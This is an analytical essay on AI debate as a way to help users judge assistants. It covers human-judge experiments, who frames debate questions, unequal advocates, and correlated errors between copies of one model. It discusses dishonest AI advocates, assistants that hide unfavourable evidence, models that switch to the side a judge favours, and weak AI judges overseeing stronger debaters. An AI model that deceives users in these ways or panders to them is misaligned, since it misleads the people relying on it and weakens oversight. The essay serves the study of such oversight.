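A debate service could tell readers which side the model itself believes. Readers could then match the model's accuracy by accepting its answer, so the debate would have to improve on that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something close to this with 192 people. Each person answered four difficult questions, about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. They could talk freely with a chatbot whose own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

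People were right 55% of the time before they had any help. Those who then talked only to the chatbot were right 69% of the time, and those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time. If they had all copied the chatbot's answer, they would have been right 75% of the time.

The planned tests found no overall benefit from reading both sides. A further analysis found that reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer in general, which helps when the answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. Their stated probabilities were also somewhat less accurate than those of people who had not read the arguments. The study used a single round of argument by an older model, so it is a weak test of what two current advocates could do, but it is the most relevant comparison so far.

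The table shows how often human judges were right in the experiments on questions without a stake. It leaves out the debates that Liu and colleagues manipulated.

| Experiment | Who argued | No arguments | One adviser | How often the adviser was right | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Human writers | 73% (with quotations) | – | – | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Human writers | 75% (with quotations) | – | – | 72% |
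| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters | – | 74% | 50% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 50% | 88% |
| Recchia and colleagues | OpenAI models from 2023 | 55% | 69% | 75% | 73% |

Percentages can't be compared across rows because the questions and judges differed. Debate clearly beat a single adviser in two rows. In both, the judge could not see the evidence and the adviser was wrong half the time.

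### What a claim about users has to beat

A debate improves on simply trusting the assistant only if the errors it helps people catch outnumber the correct answers it leads them to reject. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and a debate lets people catch half of its errors, their accuracy rises by five percentage points. That gain disappears if they also reject about 5.6% of its correct answers. If the assistant is right 75% of the time and people still catch half of its errors, they can reject up to 16.7% of its correct answers and break even. So as assistants become more accurate, people must wrongly reject a smaller share of correct answers for debate to help.

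Recchia's participants had trouble telling when the chatbot was right. Across both groups, they gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong, although in 20 of those the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected roughly 100 of its 576 correct answers. People often have this difficulty. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone.

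The claim that debate protects users against a dishonest assistant needs a different comparison. A company that wants to mislead people about a subject will have its assistant argue for the false answer every time, so the assistant's general accuracy doesn't help a user who asks about that subject. The New York University judges were right 60% of the time when a human liar argued alone and 84% of the time when the liar faced an opponent. This is a good reason to want a second advocate when there is cause to distrust the first, provided the second is really trying to win.

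To test whether debate helps in everyday use, researchers would have to compare it with a current assistant that chooses its own answer and can indicate its confidence, and give people equal time with each. They should also report how well people would have done by always accepting the assistant's answer. The study would need to be large, because an assistant that is right 90% of the time makes only 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers. Researchers could include extra questions that the assistant gets wrong and adjust the totals afterwards, but participants who noticed the errors would trust it less than they would at home.

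## Who writes the question and chooses the sides

In most experiments on debate, somebody who knew the answer chose the two sides. Kenton and colleagues, for example, took questions from multiple-choice tests and kept the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so a judge who followed the better argument would reach the truth. When a user asks about nuclear power, nobody makes sure that either side is right or that settling the question would help the user decide anything.

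### One topic, three debates

A user might want to know whether to support a planned nuclear power station. A service could turn this into a debate about whether nuclear power is dangerous, whether it is more dangerous than coal, or whether the country should build nuclear power stations or wind farms. In this example, the advocates are honest and equally skilled, and the user weighs their arguments perfectly.

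A reader who is asked whether nuclear power is dangerous will probably say yes, because reactor accidents have killed people and forced whole towns to evacuate. If asked whether it is more dangerous than coal, the same reader will probably say no, because air pollution from coal kills far more people for each unit of electricity. Both answers are correct, but people who read only about accidents are more likely to oppose a plan to use nuclear power. Whoever words the question decides what the reader compares nuclear power with, and an advocate who benefits from the wording has no reason to point this out.

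The choice between nuclear power and wind leaves out building both, building neither and using less electricity. If the wind advocate wins, the reader has learned that wind is better than nuclear power, but a nuclear station could still be better than the gas the country would otherwise burn. Leaving out an answer can also make a sensible rule misleading. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that one debater was honest, and so to accept any claim both debaters agreed on. In the energy debate, both advocates would agree that the country should build something, so a reader who followed the rule would accept that as true.

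The burden of proof can change the verdict even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the reader ends up 60% sure that the station would be safe and affordable. That is enough to answer yes if the question is whether it probably would be. If the question is whether the company has proved it, the reader might want to be 90% sure and so answer no. In American policy debate, a competitive format for students, the side that supports the proposition has to prove it, according to the forum post *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). Without a stated rule, readers may favour whatever already exists. Six chatbots did this, backing policies more often when the question described them as existing.

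Somebody also has to decide whether a question has two sides. A debate about whether wind turbines cause cancer would create false balance. But a single answer about whether to build a nuclear power station would hide a real disagreement over cost and risk, and readers might think experts had settled the question. The choice of topics can also mislead readers, even if every debate is fair. A service that often held debates about reactor accidents but never about coal smoke could leave its readers afraid of nuclear power.

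### Ambiguous words and misleading implications

Even careful researchers choose bad questions by accident. Barnes and colleagues wanted physics puzzles with one clearly right answer. While preparing the dishonest side's arguments, they realised that several promising puzzles were underspecified and had a reasonable case for a different answer. A service could similarly have a model draft the best case for each side before the debate starts, then check whether the two drafts answer the same question.

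Ambiguity caused more trouble once the debates began. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, and it does not. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning of "the iceberg" that made that step true. The honest debater had at most 250 characters to explain this to a judge who did not know the physics, and often failed.

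The team's remedy was to let a debater cross-examine a saved copy of its opponent. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air before deciding which step to attack, and either answer makes one of the steps false. In the nuclear debate, "safe" could mean that the station will cause few deaths per unit of electricity, or that it will never have a serious accident. An advocate could prove the first claim and let readers believe the second. Requiring each advocate to define such words in its opening turn would be a simple version of this remedy.

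Dishonest debaters also tried to control how everyone approached the problem. They often broke it down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they presented their own case, so the team had both debaters make a positive case and attack the other's. If the station's opponent talks only about accidents, a supporter who spends every turn disputing the accident figures has accepted that accidents are what matters.

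Each round was supposed to deal with a single disputed claim, which made misleading implications harder to expose because the honest debater had nothing to dispute if every claim was true. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to each round: given the questions and answers so far, which answer is better? The honest debater could then argue about what the true claims implied. They also asked judges to decide which of two answers was better instead of whether claims were true, because some claims have no clear truth value, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

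The team developed these rules mostly in debates among its own members and contractors, so the evidence that they work is informal. The rules also give advocates no way to change the original question. An advocate can argue that accident figures are a poor guide to whether nuclear power is dangerous, but cannot make the judge consider coal instead.

### Letting advocates choose or reject the proposition

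Giving advocates more freedom would help with some of these problems. In the three pairings of models where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, the share of wrong solutions accepted by the AI judge fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as it did without the critic, so a critic that is free to agree need not make people doubt good answers. But such a critic can agree with a correct answer to a misleading question, and then the user will see no sign of a problem.

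A commenter on the work by Barnes and colleagues suggested debates between any two answers, X and Y, instead of between X and not-X. With a yes-or-no question about energy, the "no" side may group together people who want wind farms, people who want gas and people who want to use less electricity. Separate debates would let each of them make their own case. But comparing every pair takes three debates for three answers and ten for five, which is more than most people would read, and someone still has to choose which answers to compare.

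Advocates who can choose their side may choose the one the user will like. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They recorded which answer each of four models gave consistently, then described a judge who would disagree with that answer and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides when told nothing about the judge. A service that lets advocates choose their sides should therefore hide what it knows about the user from them until they have chosen.

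In the same study, an AI judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing and whichever side each defended. The verdict therefore usually depended more on the question than on the debaters. Carro and colleagues think this was largely due to the judge's own beliefs. Some propositions may also be easier to defend.

Advocates could also be allowed to reject the proposition, but human competitions show how this can go wrong. In a comment on the post about policy debate, the debate researcher Ethan Elasky said that debaters in the most competitive formats often do not debate the announced proposition, because other strategies win more rounds. AI advocates trained to win might do the same, and a user who asked about a power station would get an argument about the meaning of "should". A safer rule might let each advocate object to the wording once, before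 the debate, and propose a replacement that the user can accept or refuse. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

### The user's own assumptions

The simplest arrangement is to debate whatever the user asks. Users know what decision they face, and a badly worded question misleads only the person who wrote it. But people with a false belief tend to build it into their questions, and AI systems tend to answer as if it were true.

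*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much a user's assumption changes a model's answer. It added a short remark to contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. The remark suggested that the answer was yes or that it was no, but gave no new information. On average, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 were more than four times as likely to answer yes when the remark favoured yes as when it favoured no. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the remark. Telling the models to ignore the remark did not work reliably and made some of them more likely to follow it. Having them work out what they would answer if the remark had suggested the opposite brought the effect close to zero in most models. The models could normally reply with only one word, so the effect may be smaller in longer answers.

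That remedy resembles what a second advocate is meant to do, and a service could apply it before the debate starts. The service could rewrite the question as someone with the opposite assumption would ask it, then look for a wording that both that person and the user would accept.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested how the company's models handle loaded questions. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A neutral question about the US border with Mexico asked about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged version said that the country was "being invaded". The models stayed close to OpenAI's standard of objectivity on neutral and mildly slanted questions, but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly liberal wording had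 the largest effect. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias, but the figure is low partly because few people ask political questions. Another OpenAI model graded the answers, using the company's own definition of bias.

### Company rules on even-handedness

Unlike an individual user, a company can see how thousands of people word the same question, test whether the wording changes its models' answers, and apply one published rule to everybody. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out such rules. Claude should use neutral terms where possible, avoid unsolicited opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should also try to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That last rule leaves Anthropic or Claude to decide which questions have more than one side.

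To check these rules, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached one topic from opposing political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

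Anthropic ran some models with their usual instructions and others without, so small differences between them mean little. It also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one was neutral but avoided the request.

For a debate service, the bigger limitation is that the test takes the two positions as given. A service that argued both sides of "Is nuclear power dangerous?" with equal care would score very well, even if its users needed a comparison with coal. Even-handedness could also make a model less likely to question a loaded prompt. One of the traits Anthropic has trained Claude on is that it is not Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". The rules apply only to Anthropic's own platforms, so another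 company could build a debate service on Claude and frame the questions as it liked.

Companies have reason to be wary of choosing the propositions for millions of debates. OpenAI says that if it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that chose the propositions would be in a similar position, and outsiders would find its choices hard to check. The newsletter post *Believe Me* points out that everyone can see how a newspaper has framed a story, whereas an AI system can give each reader a different version.

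For most questions, the best compromise is probably to keep the user's wording and show a more neutral version beside it. The user can then reject the neutral version, and the company can't change the question without anyone noticing.

### Governments and citizens' panels

A government could impose one standard on every company, and voters and courts could hold it to account. But a government also takes part in many of the arguments it would be framing, including those about power stations. In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and "woke" is a word used mostly by one political side to criticise the other. The order applies to AI systems used by the federal government, but companies may not want to build a separate model for one customer. Fortune (2025) reports that the administration's procurement rules have forced AI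 companies to adapt, and that complaints about bias can become a serious business risk. A later government with different views could push companies the other way.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) look for a standard that depends on neither a company nor a government. They use deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question competing experts and give their opinions again. If AI conversations change people's views in the same direction as this process does, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is healthy.

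Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, most of them about policy proposals from four earlier polls and the rest about travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations did not. The six models had similar effects. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.3 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, but the AI conversations did not. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views would.

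These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary assistants, but they cannot show whether a question was badly framed. The AI conversations used the same proposals as the polls, so a misleading proposal could have moved people in the same direction in both. Experts also chose what went into the polls' briefings, and Hewitt and colleagues admit that nobody can make that choice from a neutral standpoint.

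A debate service could have a panel of citizens write or approve the propositions. People with opposing views would be well placed to notice a loaded word or a missing answer, and neither the company nor the government would have the final say. This could work for questions that many people ask, such as whether to build nuclear power stations, but it would be far too slow for most others. The four polls involved about 2,460 people and covered only 65 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues had to leave out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

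## What happens when one advocate is stronger than the other

A fair question can still lead to a misleading debate if one advocate argues much better than the other. The 2018 proposal avoided this by having two copies of one model debate. Each copy could find any trick the other could, so their skill cancelled out and the truth was the only advantage left. Advocates that serve the public may not be so well matched. For example, a car dealer could pay for the best model available while the customer relies on a free one.

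Of the later designs, doubly-efficient debate tolerates a large gap in computing power between the advocates, while prover-estimator debate needs two similar systems. Economists have studied unequal advocates since the 1980s, mostly with courts and markets in mind. Their models show that an advocate can be stronger without being more eloquent, for example because it knows more than its opponent or risks less by lying.

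### When the listener can check the facts

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked in 1986 when competition between interested parties lets a naive listener learn the truth. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) summarises their answer. Their listener doesn't wonder what the parties have left out. The parties can withhold facts, but the listener can check anything they say, so lying is pointless. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener makes the same decision as someone who knows everything.

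Suppose someone is buying a used electric car, and *d\** is the price they would agree to if they knew all the facts. At any other price *d*, somebody who knows the facts must prefer *d\** and be able to prove something that moves the buyer towards it. If the seller hides a worn battery, the price is too high, and the buyer's advocate gains by producing the battery report. The seller likewise gains by mentioning new tyres that the buyer's advocate has kept quiet about, because leaving them out makes the price too low. The price *d\** is the only one at which nobody has a reason to add anything.

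The buyer's advocate can be weaker and less eloquent than the seller's, as long as it knows about the battery and can prove what it knows. But if the seller has the only copy of the battery report, the buyer overpays, however clever their advocate is.

A sceptical buyer may not need a second advocate. Milgrom and Roberts also showed, as the textbook *Game Theory* (2015) explains, that a buyer can learn the truth from one seller by assuming the least favourable meaning of every vague claim. If a label says "not more than 30% fat", the buyer assumes 30%, so a seller whose product contains 20% has a reason to say so. Rivalry therefore helps most when people don't read claims this sceptically.

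Producing evidence is free in these models, but Botelho describes a model by Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) in which each side pays for it. A plaintiff and a defendant dispute how often a coin lands heads, with heads supporting the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Both know the true rate, pay for each flip and show the jury only the flips that help them. The jury mistakes these for a random sample but still reaches the right answer, because evidence for the truth is cheaper to find. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the plaintiff needs about 1.4 flips on average to get one head, while the defendant needs about 3.3 to get one tail.

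This works only if both sides pay similar prices per flip. In a simple version, the jury starts with no bias and both sides have the same amount at stake. If the plaintiff pays *a* per flip, the defendant pays *b*, and each follows its best strategy, the jury sees heads and tails in the ratio 0.7/*a* to 0.3/*b*. At equal prices, 70% of the flips it sees are heads. That falls to 54% if the defendant pays half as much as the plaintiff, and to 19% if the defendant pays a tenth as much. A company that can search for favourable studies far more cheaply than its opponent would have the same kind of advantage, even if every study it cites is genuine.

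### An opponent or a neutral investigator

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. In the model, the parties cannot fake evidence, but they can hide it, and sometimes they have none. Shin assumed that the arbitrator's own investigation would be as informative, on average, as what each party knows. Hearing the two parties was still strictly better, because the arbitrator can decide which of them has to prove its case.

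In a simplified example where one side knows more, a seller's claim is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the seller can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, the customer's advocate can disprove it only 30% of the time. A neutral investigator who finds the answer 60% of the time (the average of those two rates) and otherwise guesses will be right 80% of the time.

Suppose the reader hears both advocates and neither has proof. This happens with 10% of true claims and 70% of false ones, so the claim is probably false. A reader who rejects every claim the seller fails to prove will be right about all the false claims and 90% of the true ones, or 95% overall. If both advocates could prove their case 60% of the time, the same rule would be right only 80% of the time, no better than the investigator. Unequal information helps this reader. An earlier version of the paper, Shin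 (1996), similarly explains that a further improvement in a party's information is worth more when the party is already better informed, which is not true of the investigator.

The reader has to know which side is better informed. A reader who guesses when neither side has proof will be right 80% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time when the seller's claim is false. AI advocates also make missing proof hard to notice, because they can always find something else to say. If a buyer asks for the battery report and the dealer's assistant talks about the low mileage instead, the buyer has to notice that the assistant hasn't produced the report.

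### When the advocates can lie

Shin warned that the result might not hold if the arbitrator could not verify the facts. Vaccari (2021) confirmed this in *Competition in Signaling*, using a model where two opposed parties know the truth but can misreport it at a cost. In that model, an investigator who usually finds something and is accurate enough can lead to better decisions than the two parties do. The case for debate is therefore stronger when readers can check what the two advocates say, and one good enough assistant may serve them better when they can't.

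Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, used a similar model to study when adding a second, opposed source helps the listener. In the model, bigger lies carry larger penalties, such as more damage to the source's reputation. In one version, the penalty for a lie of size *x* is *kx*², so a source that would gain *G* by getting its way will not tell a lie larger than √(*G*/*k*). Quadrupling the penalty for every lie therefore halves the largest lie worth telling.

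In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, a listener does better with two sources than with one if the sources differ only in which side they favour. If the sources are unequal, the listener still gains as long as the second source has enough to lose by lying, because it then restrains the first and causes few mistakes of its own. This result does not extend to an opponent that has little to lose by lying. The comparison assumes that the listener with one source is fairly trusting, because a very sceptical listener could learn almost everything from one source and might do worse with two. The result for unequal sources suggests that a debate service should choose an opponent with a reputation to lose, even if a less accountable one argues better.

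An experiment with people supports the idea that penalties help. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, gave participants maths problems from a college entrance test, each with two possible answers. They won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Two advisers who had seen the solution each recommended an answer. One adviser benefited when participants were right and the other had conflicting interests, but participants did not know which was which. The advice still helped, mainly because both advisers sometimes told the truth and participants trusted them when they agreed.

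Penalties for lying, or the threat that someone would verify the advice, often made the advisers more truthful and improved participants' answers further. Small penalties could work as well as large ones. In another condition, the advisers could give reasons and always disagreed, yet participants did better than when the advisers gave no reasons. This is encouraging for debate, but reasons for a maths answer are unusually easy to check, and both advisers knew the solution. An adviser who knew less than the other might not have had a good reason to give.

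### How much the stronger side gains

Suppose the honest advocate finds the decisive rebuttal 80% of the time when the two sides are equally strong, so a false claim survives 20% of debates. Against a much stronger liar, it might find the rebuttal only 40% of the time, and the false claim would survive 60% of debates. If the honest advocate is stronger and finds the rebuttal 95% of the time, the false claim survives only 5%.

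If a coin toss decides which side gets the better model, false claims survive 32.5% of debates on average, compared with 20% when the models are equal. Inequality can therefore do harm even when it doesn't favour the dishonest side. The honest advocate wins 80% of debates between equal models, so having the better model can raise its win rate by at most 20 points, while having the weaker one can lower it by up to 80.

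Surviving a debate is also weaker evidence that a claim is true when the opponent is weak. Suppose half of a seller's claims are true and true claims always survive. Then 83% of the surviving claims are true with equal advocates, but only 62.5% are true with the weak opponent. A reader who doesn't know that the opponent is weak will trust the surviving claims too much.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that persuasive skill makes more difference when arguing for a wrong answer than for a right one. People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. When the persuader argued for the right answer, people chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer,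 people chose that answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Claude's advantage over the human was therefore 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 when arguing for a wrong one.

Much of that difference probably arose because honest persuaders had little room to improve on 85%. In odds, Claude's advantage was about 36% when it was honest and 54% when it was not. Nobody argued the other side, so an opponent might have reduced both figures. Claude's influence also faded during the quiz, which fits with people learning that it was unreliable. Someone who consults a dealer's assistant only once would not have time to learn that.

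Elo ratings, which come from chess, are another way to measure strength. A player rated *A* should beat a player rated *B* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)). Equal players each win half the time, a lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. If an honest advocate beats an equally skilled liar 75% of the time, being right adds about 190 points to the honest advocate's rating. A liar who is 190 points stronger would then win half the time, and one who is 400 points stronger would win 77% of the time. This assumes that the advantages of being right and being skilled add together, which they may not.

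Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to estimate how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one in four games. In the debate game, the overseer was an AI judge, who succeeded by choosing the correct side. When the debaters were 400 points above the judge in general ability, the judge's estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The estimates for the other three games ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%, but random play almost never succeeds in those games, so debate's higher figure largely reflects its higher baseline. The debate estimate is also an extrapolation, because no two models on their list were more than 274 points apart.

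That gap is between the judge and the debaters, so the figure does not show what happens when one advocate is stronger than the other. The same study also found that more capable AI models were generally better judges, but more capable debaters were only about as successful at misleading them as weaker ones. Engels and colleagues had expected this because debaters work against each other. When both sides improve, the liar gets better at deceiving and the honest debater gets better at exposing the deception. If only the liar improved, nothing would offset its greater skill at deceiving.

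A direct test would have a strong model debate a weak one on questions with known answers, then repeat the debate with the sides swapped. The researchers should also ask the people who relied on the weaker model whether they noticed it was weaker. Someone whose assistant let them overpay for a car may still be satisfied with it, because they have no second purchase to compare.

### Sellers, campaigns and free assistants

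A customer's free assistant may be useful even if it is weaker than the seller's model. The critics that helped in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and most assistants probably know more about batteries than most car buyers do. But the same model wrote and criticised the solutions in those experiments, so they didn't test a critic weaker than the writer. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A free assistant might therefore catch the mistakes in an ordinary salesman's pitch but miss those in a pitch written by the best model.

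Unequal access to data is harder to overcome. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models companies and political campaigns that use personal data to choose what to tell each person, and finds that both sides can benefit. A car dealer who knows that a customer has a long commute can save time by starting with the car's range. But a dealer who learns that the customer never asks about repairs could leave them out. A campaign could likewise tell each voter only about the policies that voter will like. The effects depend on competition and on whether people are wary of how others use their data. A personal assistant may have more data about its user than any shop does, but it can't see the dealer's repair records.

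Competition between sellers does not always protect customers, because each seller mainly wants to promote its own product. Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) modelled two competing firms with some naive customers, who were not suspicious enough when a firm kept quiet about quality. The firms could exploit these customers when one firm's product was better than the other's, few customers were naive, and average quality was high. Educating consumers or making firms disclose quality could make the exploitation worse. An advocate whose only job is to represent the customer has a clearer reason to expose what the sellers leave out.

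A company could also supply the opponent for its own assistant. It might pick a cheap model to save money, or one that reliably loses. If a car dealer's assistant easily defeats a weak critic, customers might become less receptive to a good mechanic's objections, much as weak objections in McGuire's experiments made people more resistant to stronger ones. The customers would also believe they had heard both sides. Outside testers could catch this by giving the supplied critic sales pitches with known errors and publishing how many it finds.

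### Making the contest fairer

A debate service can run both advocates on the same model, with the same amount of computing and the same documents. This removes the capability gap between them, but they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the service has to use different models, it can hold the debate twice with the sides swapped. If one model wins from both sides, the result is better evidence of which model argues well than of which answer is right. A second debate doubles the user's reading unless the service shows only one debate and reports whether the result changed after the swap.

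A rule that both sides use equally strong models is much harder to enforce in a market. A dealer can write its case in advance with the best model available and give the text to a weaker one. Limits on length and speed are easier to enforce, and they removed the AI's lead over coached human debaters. They would probably do less to equalise two AI systems, since both write quickly. The stronger system may still make a better case in a hundred words, and a weaker honest advocate may need more space to explain an error.

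Making companies share what they know would address the information gap between the advocates. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied parties who can hide evidence but not fake it. The benefit of adding another party depends on whether it costs more to reveal evidence or to hide it. If revealing it is costly, perhaps because competitors will see it too, each party reveals less when there is another, because it expects the other's evidence to bring the listener closer to the truth anyway. The listener can then end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one, and making one party better informed can also leave the listener worse off.

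If hiding evidence is costly, a second party always helps. Each party gains less by hiding evidence because it expects the other to correct the false impression its silence would leave. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A similar rule could require a dealer's assistant to hand over the battery report when a customer's assistant asks for it. This seems more promising than giving the customer a cleverer model, which still couldn't produce a document that only the dealer has.

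Public money could pay for good advocates for people who can't afford them, much as it pays for defence lawyers. The price to users would matter a great deal. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an experiment in which 97% of participants chose to receive information from others when it was free, 50% when it had a small cost and 4% when the cost was larger. Even if advocates were free, users would need time to read their arguments. On political questions, a government that paid for the advocates would be funding critics of its own policies, so an independent body would have to choose the models and protect their budget.

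The same money could instead pay for a neutral assistant. The models by Shin and Vaccari suggest that an advocate is better when the other side must produce checkable records, and that an accurate neutral assistant may be better when the other side can make claims nobody can check. A service could also offer both. Botelho notes that American federal courts can appoint their own expert in a civil case, in addition to the parties' experts. Similarly, a customer whose assistant is losing to a much stronger one could ask for an independent inspection of the battery.

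## What both advocates miss when they are the same model

Running one model on both sides makes the advocates equally skilled, but it also gives them the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose a journal has retracted a study on masks and the model never learned this. If one copy cites the study, the other won't know to object. The reader may then trust the study more than if a single assistant had cited it, because two opponents seemed to accept it.

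### The chance that both miss a flaw

Correlated errors are mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same questions. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the two advocates' mistakes are independent and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. If each misses a flaw with probability *p*, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both advocates miss a flaw if their mistakes are independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. With *p* = 0.2, both advocates miss 4% of flaws when ρ is 0, about 15% when ρ is 0.7, and 20% when ρ is 1, where the second advocate finds nothing that the first misses.

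The formula also shows what a service gains by using copies. If ρ = 0.7 and one advocate has made an honest mistake, its copy will miss that mistake 76% of the time (15.2% divided by 20%). But if the advocate knows about the flaw and is hiding it, its copy probably knows too, and will miss it only 6% of the time. An independent opponent would miss the flaw 20% of the time in either case. Copies are therefore better than independent opponents at exposing deliberate tricks, but worse at correcting honest mistakes. The 2018 proposal focused mainly on tricks, but honest mistakes can also mislead the public.

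### How alike AI systems' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Neither study's figures can be used as a value for ρ, which describes how often two models go wrong together. The 60%, for example, covers only cases where both models were already wrong.

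Studies of AI juries, in which several AI judges vote, do report ρ. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the same model judge the same pairs of answers several times. The correlation between one model's votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

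In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

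Newer models are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The average was only 0.07 between leading models and much weaker open ones, so the independent partners in this study were also much less capable.

Using a model with a very different design may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied a model that gives only probabilities, without writing out its reasoning. They had three ordinary language models judge the items behind 84 of its most confident errors. The language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. However, the human raters had disagreed on many of those items.

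### From judges to advocates

These studies measured models that judge or answer questions, not advocates. Jurors all get the same instructions, while an advocate is told to look for faults in the other side's case. A copy that would accept a flawed claim as a juror might find the flaw when told to attack the claim. The correlation between two advocates could therefore be well below 0.97, although telling a model to attack won't give it facts it never learned.

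Studies of AI systems that check each other's work come closer to testing what two copies of the same model would both miss. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that checking helped more when the checker came from a different family than the model that wrote the solution. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong solutions. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every checker accepted its own errors more readily than other models' errors, although it was not told which model had written each answer.

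In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a more independent one.

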